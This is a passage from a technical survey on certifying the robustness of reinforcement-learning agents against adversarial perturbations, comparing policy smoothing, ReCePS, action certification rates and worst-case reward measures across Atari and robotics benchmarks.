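For whole episodes at the training budgets, the only evidence is reward under attack. The table shows averages over 100 episodes under the MAD attack:

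| Task | Budget | MBPO | SA-PPO | RADIAL-PPO | CAROL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 2,874 | 3,214 | 3,100 | 3,201 |
| Ant | 0.05 | 406 | 5,327 | 4,479 | 5,362 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.075 | 2,315 | 3,232 | 3,410 | 3,962 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 3,617 | 4,444 | 3,023 | 3,774 |

CAROL does best in HalfCheetah, roughly ties with SA-PPO in Ant and Hopper, and does worse than SA-PPO in Walker2d. Attacks stronger than MAD have reduced the reward of similar agents much further, so the rewards measured under MAD may be well above the worst case.

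## How can a lower bound on total reward be proved by adding noise?

If an agent adds random noise to everything it observes, a limited attack can shift the distribution of its total reward across games by only a bounded amount. Experimenters can therefore record many noisy games without an attacker and use the results to calculate a lower bound on the expected reward under such an attack. The method works for games of chance, agents with memory and simulated robots, but it proves little about attacks that change every pixel at every step.

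### Why reward seemed out of reach in 2020

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues certified actions but left reward to future work because uncertified steps create too many paths to simulate, which they called "impractical for typical settings". Games also start from random states, and a robot's physics is usually too complex to turn limits on its commands into limits on reward.

All three difficulties come from trying to derive a guarantee about reward from guarantees about single actions. A year later, *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) allowed actions to change and put a lower bound directly on total reward. In Pong, for example, a wrong move matters when the ball is close to the paddle but hardly matters when the ball is flying away.

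### Policy smoothing

In policy smoothing, the agent adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in its observation at each step, then follows its usual policy. Because it draws the noise only once per step, this takes little more computation than running the policy without noise. The smoothed policy that Wu and colleagues use to certify single actions instead averages Q-values over many noisy copies of the observation.

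The attacker has one budget B for the whole episode. If ‖ε₁‖, ‖ε₂‖ and so on are the lengths of its changes at each step (the square root of the sum of squared changes to the individual numbers), then

√(‖ε₁‖² + ‖ε₂‖² + …) ≤ B

The attacker can divide this budget as it likes. In Pong, it can use all of it when the ball is near the paddle.

Now take any yes-or-no outcome of an episode, such as winning. If the noisy agent wins with probability at least p when nobody interferes, then against every attacker within the budget

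probability of winning ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

Φ(z) is the share of the area under the standard bell curve to the left of z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Suppose an agent wins 90% of its noisy games with σ = 0.2. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, and a budget of 0.2 subtracts 0.2/0.2 = 1 from this. The lower bound on the agent's win rate is therefore Φ(0.28), or 61%.

| Total budget B | Guaranteed share of wins |
|---|---|
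| 0 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 78% |
| 0.2 | 61% |
| 0.3 | 41% |
| 0.4 | 24% |

Only the ratio B/σ matters, so doubling the noise would double the budget in every row if the agent still won 90% of its games. However, the agent usually wins fewer games with more noise.

### Why an attacker who reacts breaks the usual proof

The same formula was already known from image classification, where the proof is simpler. An attacker changes an image once, and the classifier then adds noise. Without the attack, the noisy images form a bell curve centred on the original. The attack moves the centre by at most B and leaves the curve's shape unchanged.

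The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, then identifies the worst case. Of all the sets of noisy images that have probability p under the original curve, the one that loses the most probability under the shifted curve contains the images that the attack makes least likely relative to their original likelihood. For two bell curves of the same shape, this set is everything on one side of a flat boundary, and the formula gives its new probability.

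In a game, the attacker sees the agent's first action before choosing its second change, and that action carries information about the noise. Suppose an agent goes up when noise pushes a reading above some level, and down otherwise. The attacker could raise the next reading after every "up" and lower it after every "down". Over many games, the noisy readings would no longer form one shifted bell curve, because the second shift would depend on the first draw of noise. The proof for images does not apply to such a distribution.

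Kumar and colleagues repair it in three stages:

1. They replace any attacker who chooses at random with one who follows a fixed rule. Some sequence of random choices must do at least as much harm as the average, so a fixed rule can always match a random one.
2. They work backwards from the end of the game. Once everything up to a given step is fixed, the remaining changes can be treated as fixed too, and the remaining noise is an ordinary bell curve again. The worst case then depends only on the combined length of the changes, not on their direction or on how the attacker divides them between steps. The last two changes can therefore be merged into one at the earlier step. Repeating this moves the whole budget to a single number in the first observation.
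3. What remains is one bell curve shifted by B. In the worst case for the 90% agent, it wins whenever the noise in that number is below σΦ⁻¹(0.9), or 0.256. A shift of 0.2 leaves room for noise of only 0.056, which is 0.28 standard deviations, and the noise stays below that 61% of the time.

Reacting to earlier steps can help an attacker in a particular game, but it cannot push the result below this worst case.

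The worst case occurs in an artificial one-step game. The agent takes one action if the first number it sees is below a threshold and another otherwise, and only the first action earns a reward. Since the formula is exact for this game, no better formula can hold for every agent and every environment without using some knowledge of the game.

The proof makes no assumption about how the game or the agent works, so it also holds when the agent remembers earlier observations, when its actions are motor commands, or when the game starts in a random state.

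### From one outcome to an expected score

A score has many possible values, so Kumar and colleagues apply the formula once for each threshold that the score could pass. When scores are whole numbers from zero upwards, the expected score is the sum of the probabilities of scoring at least 1, at least 2, and so on. Suppose a noisy agent never scores more than 3:

| Outcome | No attack | Guaranteed when B = σ |
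|---|---|---|
| At least 1 point | 99% | 91% |
| At least 2 points | 90% | 61% |
| At least 3 points | 50% | 16% |
| Expected score | 2.39 | 1.68 |

Experimenters have to estimate these probabilities from recorded games. If an agent wins 9,000 of 10,000 noisy games, its true win rate is at least about 89.5%, with 95% confidence. Using 89.5% instead of 90% lowers the guarantee at B = σ from 61% to 60%.

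For many thresholds at once, Kumar and colleagues can use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which limits the error in all the estimated probabilities together. With m games and an accepted error probability of α, the allowance is

√(ln(2/α) ÷ 2m)

The DKW inequality's margin of error is 1.4 percentage points for 10,000 games and α = 5%, which noticeably weakens the guarantee when the pass rate is near 100%. If the agent passes some threshold in all 10,000 games, the inequality supports a rate of only 98.6%, and the guarantee at a budget of 2σ is 58%. Estimating 200 thresholds separately, with the 5% divided among them, supports a rate of 99.92% and a guarantee of 87%. Kumar and colleagues used separate estimates for one of their tasks and found that the certificates were slightly better overall.

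The number of games played limits the guarantee, even if the agent wins them all. An agent that wins 10,000 noisy games out of 10,000 has a true win rate of at least 99.97%, and Φ⁻¹(0.9997) = 3.43. The guaranteed win rate therefore falls below 50% once the budget exceeds 3.43σ, however good the agent is.

### Four tests and a failure

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on four tasks:

- In Cartpole, the pole-balancing task described earlier, the agent earns a point for each of up to 200 steps.
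- In Mountain Car, it has 999 steps to drive a car to its destination, which earns 1 point. The action is a continuous acceleration.
- In a shortened Pong, the game ends after one goal, typically after about 100 steps, and the agent earns 1 point if it scored.
- In Freeway, they used the harder setting and stopped after 250 steps.

The agents were trained with noise and then played 10,000 noisy games per setting to produce certificates with 95% confidence. On one graphics card, 10,000 games took about half an hour in Cartpole (about 0.2 seconds each) and about four hours in Freeway (about 1.4 seconds each). The same games give a bound for every budget.

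The two Atari games also used "sticky" actions, meaning the game sometimes altered the agent's moves at random. Without this, an agent could have memorised a winning sequence and ignored the screen, making it immune to any change in its observations.

For comparison, they attacked ordinary agents without noise. To save its budget for important moments, the attack changes an observation only when some action's Q-value is below the best one by more than a set margin. It then changes the observation just enough to make the agent take that action.

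In the shortened Pong and in Cartpole, the noisy agent's guaranteed reward was higher than the reward the ordinary agent actually earned under this attack, so the noisy agent is provably more robust at those budgets.

The noisy agents did much better than their guarantees when attacked. Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the bound was loose or the attack was weak. The attack averaged the Q-values over 128 noise samples and tried to give a bad action the highest average. But the agent acts on a single new noise sample, which the attacker cannot predict, so an attack that works on average can still fail at any given step.

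The method failed for a full game of Pong, which ends when one player has 21 goals, because its certified lower bounds no longer exceeded the ordinary agent's reward under attack. The formula allows for a worst case in which one early change ruins all later reward, but each round of Pong has little effect on the next. The attacker's total budget also grows with the square root of the number of rounds, while the amount of noise an agent can tolerate stays the same.

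Suppose an attacker may use a budget of σ in each round, and an outcome has a proven rate of 99.97%. The guaranteed rate is over 99% after one round but only about 6% after 25 rounds, when the total budget is 5σ.

### Bounds on the mean and on a percentile

Wu and colleagues also derived reward bounds in 2021 for an agent that draws noise once per step. They limit the length of the change at each step to ε, so the combined change over an episode of H steps has length at most ε√H, which replaces B.

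Their mean bound uses a limit on how fast the average reward can change:

expected reward under attack ≥ noisy average − 0.80 × (J_max − J_min) × ε√H/σ

J_max and J_min are the highest and lowest totals possible in the game, and 0.80 is √(2/π). For the agent that wins 90% of its games, a total length equal to σ gives a bound of 0.90 − 0.80, or 10%, while policy smoothing guarantees 61%.

The constant is twice as large as it needs to be, since the steepest slope of Φ is only 0.40. Halving it would raise the bound to 50%. The rest of the gap arises because the bound uses the steepest slope everywhere. The bound is even weaker for long games with a wide range of scores. In a full game of Pong, where scores span 42 points, the same attack would lower the bound by 34 points. Wu and colleagues call the mean bound "too loose to have any practical usage".

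Their percentile bound does not need the range of scores. Under attack, the p-th percentile of the reward is at least as high as the p′-th percentile without an attack, where

p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H/σ)

For the median, p is 50%. If the total length is σ, p′ is 16%. An agent that makes at least 20 crossings in 84% of its noisy Freeway games will therefore have a median of at least 20 under attack. If the total length is 2σ, p′ drops to 2%.

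A bound on the median does not rule out frequent low scores, because an agent with a median of 20 may still score nothing in 49% of its games. The bound also stops working when p′ becomes too small to estimate. For the median, with 10,000 games and 95% confidence, this happens at a perturbation of 3.43σ. Beyond that, even the lowest recorded score is not a safe estimate.

Wu and colleagues warn that neither bound holds against an attacker who adapts during the game, because their proof assumes the noise sequence is known in advance. Kumar and colleagues later showed that even an adaptive attacker can raise the probability of a bad outcome from p′ to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p′) + B/σ). Setting B to ε√H makes this limit exactly p, so the percentile bound also holds against such an attacker.

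In tests by Wu and colleagues, rewards under projected gradient descent attacks never fell below the bounds, and the percentile bound was much tighter than the mean bound. RADIAL-DQN had the best percentile bounds in Freeway, and the two versions of SA-DQN had the best in Pong. More noise steadily improved the bounds for all three in Freeway but barely helped a standard DQN. Unlike their tree search, this method needs only a fixed number of recorded games, so its computation does not grow exponentially with episode length.

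### Finding the worst reweighting

*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) treats an attack as a change in how often each possible game occurs. An attack makes bad games more common, but any game it can produce could also occur by chance without the attack, because of the added noise.

Let p(τ) be the probability density of a complete game τ without an attack and q(τ) its density with one. The ratio z(τ) = q(τ)/p(τ) shows how much more common the attack makes that game. If J(τ) is the total reward, then

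expected reward under attack = average of z(τ) × J(τ) over games without an attack

The worst attack has the weights z that minimize this average. The weights must average 1, and they cannot be too far from 1 because the budget limits how different q can be from p. Mu and colleagues measure this difference with an f-divergence, which is the average of f(z) for some convex function f with f(1) = 0.

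There are infinitely many possible weightings, but a duality theorem reduces the problem to a search over two numbers, ν (which must be positive) and η:

expected reward under attack ≥ ν × [η − average of f\*(η + ε_D − J(τ)/ν)]

Here ε_D is the largest divergence the budget allows, and f\*(x) is the highest value of xy − f(y) over all positive y. Every choice of ν and η gives a valid lower bound, so a poor search makes the bound looser but not wrong. The search is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software solves quickly. Mu and colleagues use 1,000 games to choose ν and η and 10,000 new games to compute the bound with 99% confidence.

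The guarantee depends on the choice of divergence. Total variation distance limits how much probability the attacker can move from good games to bad ones. When B = σ, that limit is 38 percentage points, so an agent that wins 90% of its games without an attack is guaranteed to win only 52% under attack. The hockey-stick divergence counts only increases in probability beyond λ times the original value. With λ set to about 2.2, the guaranteed win rate is 61%, the same as with policy smoothing.

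#### Is it tighter?

Mu and colleagues report higher lower bounds than policy smoothing gives in Cartpole and Freeway as the budget grows, most clearly in Freeway. The advantage shrinks with more noise, and they suggest this is because scores vary more, which makes the averages in the optimisation less accurate. Their method took 0.016 seconds per budget in Cartpole, compared with 0.039 for policy smoothing, and both methods took about 0.03 seconds in Freeway. They describe the mean bound from Wu and colleagues as too weak to compete with either.

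They also prove that their bound is never looser than one based on a limited set of score thresholds. With unlimited games and a threshold at every possible score, however, policy smoothing's bound cannot be improved. In a one-step game where the score falls steadily as the noise in one number rises, shifting that number by B lowers the probability of passing each threshold to its guaranteed minimum, all at the same time. Any bound computed only from the recorded scores and the ratio B/σ must hold for this game, so it cannot be higher than policy smoothing's.

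The measured advantage should therefore come from how the two methods handle a limited number of games or thresholds. The DKW allowance is a likely cause, since it lowers the bound most at large budgets.

#### Other kinds of change

Mu and colleagues also certify against attacks whose budget limits the sum of the absolute changes to all numbers over the episode. They use the total variation distance, which is 2Φ(B/(2σ)) − 1 for a shift of length B. (Their printed formula differs and would give a distance of 0.32 even with no change.) Policy smoothing already covers these attacks, because the length of a change is never more than the sum of the absolute changes. Its guarantee in the 90% example is also stronger, at 61% instead of 52%.

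Their certificate for attacks that change the agent's actions instead of its observations is more novel. The attacker's budget is the number of actions it may change. Noise in the observations does not help against these attacks, so the agent adds randomness to its actions and sometimes takes one that it does not prefer. A game with a changed action could then also have happened by chance without an attack, which makes it possible to compare the distributions of games with and without the attack.

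Suppose an agent chooses between two actions and takes the one it does not prefer 10% of the time. An attack that reverses its preference at one step can make a sequence of play at most 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9, times as likely. If the agent loses 1% of its games without an attack, it loses at most 9% with one reversal and 81% with two. If it takes the other action 30% of the time and still loses only 1% without an attack, the limits are 2.3% and 5.4%.

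Mu and colleagues use another measure, the Rényi divergence, in their calculation. In Cartpole, they too found that more random actions made the agent more robust to attack.

### Which agent, and which reward?

Like the certified radius for single actions, all these guarantees hold only while the agent runs with the added noise. The noise can lower the agent's reward even without an attack, and the bound starts from that lower reward.

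The guarantee applies to the expected reward, a percentile of the reward or the probability of some outcome over all the games that could arise under the test conditions, so a single game may still go badly. A confidence level of 95% or 99% means there is at most a 5% or 1% chance that the recorded games were misleadingly good.

A lower bound on total reward does not guarantee that an agent's individual actions stay the same under attack. An agent could have a high guaranteed reward even if an attacker could change its action at nearly every step.

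### A budget for each step or for the whole episode

The action certification rate (ACR) usually allows every pixel to change by up to 1/255 in every frame. Policy smoothing limits the combined length of all changes in the episode. Changing every pixel of an 84 by 84 frame by 1/255 gives a length of 0.33, as calculated earlier, so doing this in all H frames gives a total length of 0.33 × √H.

| Change | Total length |
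|---|---|
| One pixel by 51 brightness steps, in one frame | 0.20 |
| Every pixel by one step, in one frame | 0.33 |
| Every pixel by one step, in 100 frames | 3.3 |
| Every pixel by one step, in 250 frames | 5.2 |

A total budget of 0.2 allows only the first change, while the usual ACR budget allows the last three but not the first. Each budget allows changes that the other doesn't, so a reward guarantee at B = 0.2 can't be compared directly with an ACR at ε = 0.2.

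Kumar and colleagues also count each frame only once. Their agents see several frames at a time, and a changed frame keeps the same change for as long as the agent uses it. Fischer and colleagues instead let the attacker change all four frames again for each certificate.

A certificate for a per-step budget can be converted into one for a total budget, or the reverse, but only by assuming the worst-case attack. To cover a budget of ε at every step of an H-step episode, policy smoothing needs a total budget of ε√H. An attacker with a total budget of B could use it all on one frame, so an action certificate would need a radius of B at every step. Converting a per-step budget to a total budget and back therefore multiplies it by √H, which is 10 for an episode of 100 steps.

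This conversion requires a lot of noise in Atari games. For an agent that won all 10,000 noisy games, guaranteeing even a 50% chance of winning a 100-step game when every pixel in every frame can change by one brightness step requires a σ of at least 3.3 ÷ 3.43, or about 0.96. That is almost the full range from black to white. Wu and colleagues found a range of σ suitable for most agents in Pong, with 0.03 at the top. At that value, the same calculation covers changes with a total length of 0.10, less than a third of the length needed to change every pixel by one brightness step in a single frame.

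## Do agents with better action certificates earn more reward under attack?

In the published Atari results, every agent with an action certification rate (ACR) of at least 47% kept more than 90% of its clean reward under attack at the same budget. But among these agents, a higher ACR did not reliably mean a higher reward. Of the agents with an ACR of zero, some lost all of their reward under attack and others lost none.

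### Certified regions and clean scores

Fischer and colleagues measured the average provable region and the average score of the same agents in five games. The regions below are in brightness steps:

| Game | Standard DQN, region | Standard DQN, score | RS-DQN, region | RS-DQN, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.000 | 33.00 | 2.028 | 32.53 |
| Boxing | 0.000 | 95.87 | 1.383 | 90.47 |
| Bank Heist | 0.001 | 222.00 | 1.373 | 154.00 |
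| Road Runner | 0.000 | 9,407 | 1.233 | 5,167 |
| Pong | 0.000 | 20.20 | 1.075 | 5.13 |

The standard DQN scores higher in all five games and has almost no provable region in any of them. But these are clean scores, so they measure only how well each agent plays without an attack.

The scores under attack in the same paper come from a different version of RS-DQN, which learned from attacked images instead of using bound propagation. Fischer and colleagues report no certified regions for this version. In Pong, it scored 15.87 under a four-step projected gradient descent (PGD) attack, while the version with certificates scored 5.13 without an attack. In Road Runner, the scores were 9,293 under attack and 5,167 without. In the other three games, the certified version's clean score was higher than the other version's score under attack.

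Later papers often list RS-DQN with a score of 18.13 under attack in Pong. That score comes from another agent, which learned from attacked images while an attacker also interfered with its training, so it can't be paired with the region of 1.075 either.

If every certified region in Pong had reached one brightness step, the certified agent would have been guaranteed its 5.13 points in the recorded games against attacks of that size. The standard DQN fell to −20.73 under attack, so the certified agent would have been the better choice against an attacker, despite being the weaker player. The average region of 1.075 does not establish this, because the regions at some time steps may be much smaller.

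### Two versions of SA-DQN

Zhang and colleagues did measure both properties on the same agents. They trained one version of SA-DQN with attacks and another with bound propagation, and tested each over 50 episodes with a budget of 1/255:

| Game | Training | ACR | Clean reward | Reward under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | attacks | 0% | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Pong | bound propagation | 100% | 21.0 | 21.0 |
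| Freeway | attacks | 0% | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Freeway | bound propagation | 100% | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Bank Heist | attacks | 0% | 1,245 | 1,006 |
| Bank Heist | bound propagation | 98.4% | 1,235 | 1,232 |
| Road Runner | attacks | 0% | 34,032 | 20,402 |
| Road Runner | bound propagation | 47.5% | 44,638 | 44,732 |

In three games, the version with the better certificates earned more under attack, even though its clean reward was lower in two of them. In Pong the two versions tied.

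The size of the ACR is a much weaker guide to reward under attack than the ranking suggests. The attack-trained version has an ACR of zero in every game, but it lost nothing in Pong, 19% of its reward in Bank Heist, 30% in Freeway and 40% in Road Runner. The other version lost almost nothing in any game, whether its ACR was 100% or 47.5%.

Its Road Runner result also held under a longer attack, with the agent averaging 44,678 points against 50 rounds of PGD instead of 10. Because scores in that game vary widely between episodes, the data are consistent with a true loss of up to about 6%, but not with a loss proportional to the share of uncertified steps, which is more than half.

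### The largest set of paired results

Oikarinen and colleagues tested standard agents, SA-DQN and their own RADIAL agents against 10-round untargeted PGD, averaging over 20 runs. They also tested agents trained with A3C in every game except Freeway, which A3C did not learn. Nie and colleagues list the same figures for these agents and add results for WocaR-DQN, whose training estimates the agent's worst-case reward and tries to raise it, and for their own method, SortRL.

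The table combines results from the two papers. GWC (Greedy Worst-Case Reward) is the reward an agent earns by taking the lowest-rated action that the certified limits allow at each step. A dash means neither paper gives a figure.

| Game | Agent | ACR at 1/255 | Clean reward | Attack at 1/255 | Attack at 5/255 | GWC at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | DQN | 0% | 33.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
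| Freeway | RADIAL-DQN | 99.82% | 33.2 | 33.35 | 29.1 | 33.25 |
| Freeway | WocaR-DQN | 99.90% | 31.2 | 31.2 | 21.1 | – |
| Freeway | SortRL | 99.94% | 33.91 | 33.83 | 33.92 | – |
| Freeway | SA-DQN | 100% | 30.0 | 30.0 | 27.65 | 30.0 |
| Pong | DQN | 0% | 21 | −21 | −20.85 | −21 |
| Pong | A3C | 0% | 21 | 21 | −17.85 | −21 |
| Pong | WocaR-DQN | 59.05% | 21 | 21 | −20.7 | – |
| Pong | RADIAL-A3C | 75.53% | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
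| Pong | RADIAL-DQN | 89.49% | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Pong | SA-DQN | 100% | 21 | 21 | −19.75 | 21 |
| Pong | SortRL | 100% | 21 | 21 | 21 | – |
| Road Runner | DQN | 0% | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Road Runner | A3C | 0% | 34,420 | 31,040 | 350 | 0 |
| Road Runner | SA-DQN | 60.20% | 45,870 | 44,300 | 3,350 | 0 |
| Road Runner | RADIAL-A3C | 92.33% | 34,825 | 31,960 | 31,545 | 31,885 |
| Road Runner | WocaR-DQN | 98.41% | 44,156 | 44,079 | 3,490 | – |
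| Road Runner | RADIAL-DQN | 99.42% | 44,495 | 44,445 | 23,820 | 45,770 |
| Road Runner | SortRL | 99.98% | 43,697 | 44,596 | 40,905 | – |
| Bank Heist | DQN | 0% | 1,325.5 | 29.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Bank Heist | A3C | 0% | 1,109 | 1,102.5 | 115 | 0.5 |
| Bank Heist | RADIAL-A3C | 71.84% | 1,036.5 | 975 | 712 | 851.5 |
| Bank Heist | WocaR-DQN | 96.75% | 1,220 | 1,220 | 1,094 | – |
| Bank Heist | SA-DQN | 97.63% | 1,237.6 | 1,237 | 1,130 | 1,196.5 |
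| Bank Heist | RADIAL-DQN | 98.17% | 1,349.5 | 1,349.5 | 1,182.5 | 1,344.5 |
| Bank Heist | SortRL | 99.69% | 1,323.8 | 1,325.6 | 1,317.8 | – |
| Bank Heist | SortRL, copying RADIAL-DQN | 99.93% | 1,342.8 | 1,340.8 | 1,341.1 | – |

At 1/255, all 20 agents with a positive ACR kept more than 91% of their clean reward. The lowest ACR among them was 59%, so even partially certified agents lost little reward under this attack. The attack may have been too weak to exploit the uncertified steps.

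Agents with an ACR of zero can lose almost all their reward under attack or keep most of it. In this table and the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, 15 agents have no certified steps. Eight of them lost almost all their reward at 1/255. These were the standard DQN and a DQN that Zhang and colleagues trained on attacked frames, each in the same four games. The other seven, the A3C agents and the attack-trained SA-DQN agents, kept about 60% or more.

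Oikarinen and colleagues give two reasons why standard A3C might resist small attacks. Its network uses max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest value in each small patch and so ignore many slight changes. It also takes more random actions during training, so it may learn to recover from the occasional wrong move, an ability the ACR does not measure.

### Do the rankings agree?

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings match. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. For n agents without ties, it is

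1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

In Freeway, ranked from lowest to highest, the five agents compare as follows at 1/255:

| Agent | Rank by ACR | Rank by reward under attack | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| WocaR-DQN | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| SortRL | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| SA-DQN | 5 | 2 | 9 |

The squared rank differences add up to 14, so the rank correlation is 1 − 84/120 = 0.30. Two unrelated rankings of five agents would match at least this well about a third of the time.

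The same calculation, with tied agents sharing their average rank, gives these correlations between the ACR at 1/255 and the reward under attack:

| Game | All agents, attack at 1/255 | All agents, attack at 5/255 | Positive ACR only, attack at 1/255 | Positive ACR only, attack at 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.40 | 0.00 |
| Pong | 0.52 | 0.53 | undefined | 0.34 |
| Road Runner | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
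| Bank Heist | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

The rankings agree closely in Bank Heist and Road Runner and only loosely in Freeway and Pong. Leaving out the agents with no certified steps weakens the agreement in most cases. In Pong, every remaining agent wins by 21 points at 1/255, so there is no ranking to compare.

Many of these numbers depend on small differences. In Freeway, the four agents with a positive ACR all lie between 99.82% and 100%, and a few frames could reorder them. In Road Runner, four agents are within 520 points of each other at 1/255, which is less than the standard error of any of their averages. The agents are also related, so ordinary significance tests would overstate the evidence. For instance, RADIAL-DQN and SA-DQN use the same network design, and one SortRL agent learned by copying RADIAL-DQN.

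The ACR figures may not be fully comparable either, because SortRL's rates come from its score margins and the other agents' rates from bound propagation.

### How much is just clean reward?

An agent that plays well without an attacker starts from a higher reward. Among the agents with a positive ACR, the ranking by clean reward exactly matches the ranking by reward under attack at 1/255 in both Freeway and Bank Heist, while the ACR's rank correlation with reward under attack is only −0.40 in Freeway and 0.83 in Bank Heist. Hardly any of these agents loses reward at this budget, so the ranking under attack mostly reflects how well they play without an attacker.

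At an attack size of 5/255, clean reward predicts reward under attack much less reliably. In Road Runner, its correlation with reward under attack is −0.80, compared with 0.70 for the ACR. SA-DQN has the highest clean reward of the seven agents in that game but keeps only 7% of it under attack.

A fairer test therefore compares the ACR with the share of clean reward that an agent keeps under attack. At 5/255, the correlation between the two is 0.60 in Freeway, 0.70 in Road Runner and 0.83 in Bank Heist, again excluding agents with no certified steps. Dividing by clean reward removes most of the apparent conflict in Freeway, where SA-DQN has a perfect ACR and the lowest clean reward but keeps 92% of that reward. Each correlation is still based on only four to six agents.

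### Beyond the certified budget

The ACR covers only changes within the budget used to compute it. In Pong, SA-DQN and SortRL both have an ACR of 100% at 1/255. When the budget rises to 5/255, SA-DQN loses by almost 20 points, while SortRL still wins every game by 21. RADIAL-DQN also wins every game, despite its lower ACR of 89.49%.

SA-DQN's regions in Pong could all be just larger than one brightness step, while RADIAL-DQN could have some very small regions and many large ones. Computing the ACR at 5/255 as well would help distinguish these cases.

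Even so, the ACR at 1/255 is often a useful hint about how much reward an agent will earn under larger attacks. The clearest example is standard A3C and RADIAL-A3C, which differ in their training. In Bank Heist at 1/255, standard A3C has no certified steps but earns 1,102.5 points, more than RADIAL-A3C's 975. At 3/255, standard A3C earns only 534.5 points and RADIAL-A3C earns 949. In Road Runner, the two agents earn almost the same at 1/255, but at 3/255 standard A3C earns 3,025 points and RADIAL-A3C earns 29,920. This is likely because training that narrows the certified limits at one budget also makes the network's outputs change more slowly beyond that budget.

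An agent with a higher action certification rate (ACR) can earn less reward under attack. In Road Runner, WocaR-DQN has an ACR of 98.41% but scores only 3,490 points under attacks of size 5/255, while RADIAL-A3C has an ACR of 92.33% and scores 31,545.

SortRL has a very high ACR and earns the best or joint-best reward at 5/255 in all four games. Averaged over the games, it loses less than 2% of its clean reward, compared with about 18% for RADIAL-DQN. Nie and colleagues also attacked it in Freeway at 20/255, where it scored 27.2, compared with 21.2 for the best earlier method, which fine-tunes RADIAL-DQN on increasingly strong attacks. These results support the idea that wide certified margins protect reward, but SortRL's unusual network design may help in other ways.

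### Does GWC predict reward better?

Oikarinen and colleagues consider GWC a better indicator of robust performance than ACR. They point to Freeway and Pong, where they say SA-DQN has the higher ACR but RADIAL-DQN has the higher GWC and earns more reward under PGD attacks.

The Freeway figures are correct, but they do not show that the ACR misses a weakness. RADIAL-DQN's GWC of 33.25 is 3.25 higher than SA-DQN's 30.0, but their clean rewards already differ by 3.2. Neither agent loses reward at 1/255, and SA-DQN's perfect ACR correctly implies that it loses none in the recorded games. An alternative version of RADIAL-DQN is a clearer example. It has an ACR of 100% in Freeway and a GWC equal to its clean reward, but that reward is only 21.75. GWC has the advantage of reflecting both certification and clean reward in one number.

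In Pong, SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN both have a GWC of 21 at 1/255, and their rewards under PGD are also tied at 1/255 and 3/255. RADIAL-DQN earns more only at 5/255, where SA-DQN's reward collapses. Neither the ACR nor the GWC at 1/255 covers attacks of that size, and SA-DQN's GWC predicts the collapse no better than its ACR does.

A comparison across all the agents for which Oikarinen and colleagues report both measures is more favourable to GWC. The figures are rank correlations with reward under PGD at 1/255:

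| Game | Agents | ACR | GWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Pong | 5 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Road Runner | 5 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Bank Heist | 5 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

GWC does better in three games, though only slightly in two of them. It does worse in Road Runner because of SA-DQN, which earns 44,300 points under PGD but has a GWC of 0. About 40% of SA-DQN's steps are uncertified, so the greedy path has many chances to take a bad action. As with the standard A3C agent in Pong, it is unclear whether PGD missed a weakness or the certified limits are too wide. If a better attack could bring SA-DQN's reward close to zero, its GWC would be accurate and its ACR of 60% would look too optimistic.

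The standard DQN scores as unsafe on both measures, with an ACR of zero and the lowest possible GWC in every game, and it does collapse under attack in all of them. But in Pong, the standard A3C agent has the same two scores and wins every match at 1/255.

### Eighty frames of Freeway

Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the measures with the Absolute Worst-Case Reward (AWC), which requires searching every path that the certified limits allow. To keep the search manageable, they used only the first 80 frames of Freeway and asked whether RADIAL-DQN completed its first crossing in that time. They ran 20 episodes at each of five budgets between 1 and 1.5 brightness steps.

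AWC counted an episode as a success only if every possible path led to a crossing, while GWC required this only of the greedy path. The two agreed in every episode at budgets of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5. At 1.3 and 1.4, they agreed in 37 of 40 episodes, and in the other three GWC wrongly counted a success. Oikarinen and colleagues also plotted the ACR, which followed AWC less closely than GWC did.

The test supports using GWC in place of AWC to save computation, but some of the agreement between them is guaranteed because GWC can never be lower than AWC. They can disagree only when the greedy path succeeds and some other path fails. When every path succeeds, they must agree, so only episodes with at least one failing path test the greedy shortcut. The published agreement percentages do not separate these episodes from the rest.

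The result is weaker evidence against the ACR because it comes from one agent, one game and a yes-or-no outcome. AWC cannot rise as the budget grows, and neither can the ACR if the recorded games stay the same. Both measures must then give the five budgets the same order, apart from ties, so they can differ only in how steeply they fall. The ACR can fall gradually as individual steps lose their certificates, while the guaranteed crossing may disappear at once when one important step loses its certificate. This difference does not show how well the ACR ranks different agents.

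All three measures also rely on the same bound propagation, so limits that are too wide can make them wrong together.

### Nine training methods with added noise

Wu and colleagues compared action certificates with reward certificates for agents that receive noisy observations. In Freeway and Pong, they tested six training methods: standard DQN, training with random noise, training on attacked frames, the two versions of SA-DQN, and RADIAL-DQN. In Cartpole and in Highway, a simple driving simulation, they added CARRL, which chooses the action with the best certified lower limit; NoisyNet, which randomises the network's weights; and GradDQN, which trains on attacked states and concentrates on the worst outcomes.

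The leading methods were:

| Environment | Most stable actions | Highest guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway, σ up to 1.0 | RADIAL-DQN | RADIAL-DQN |
| Pong | SA-DQN (bound propagation) | SA-DQN (one or both versions) |
| Cartpole, more noise | CARRL | CARRL or RADIAL-DQN |
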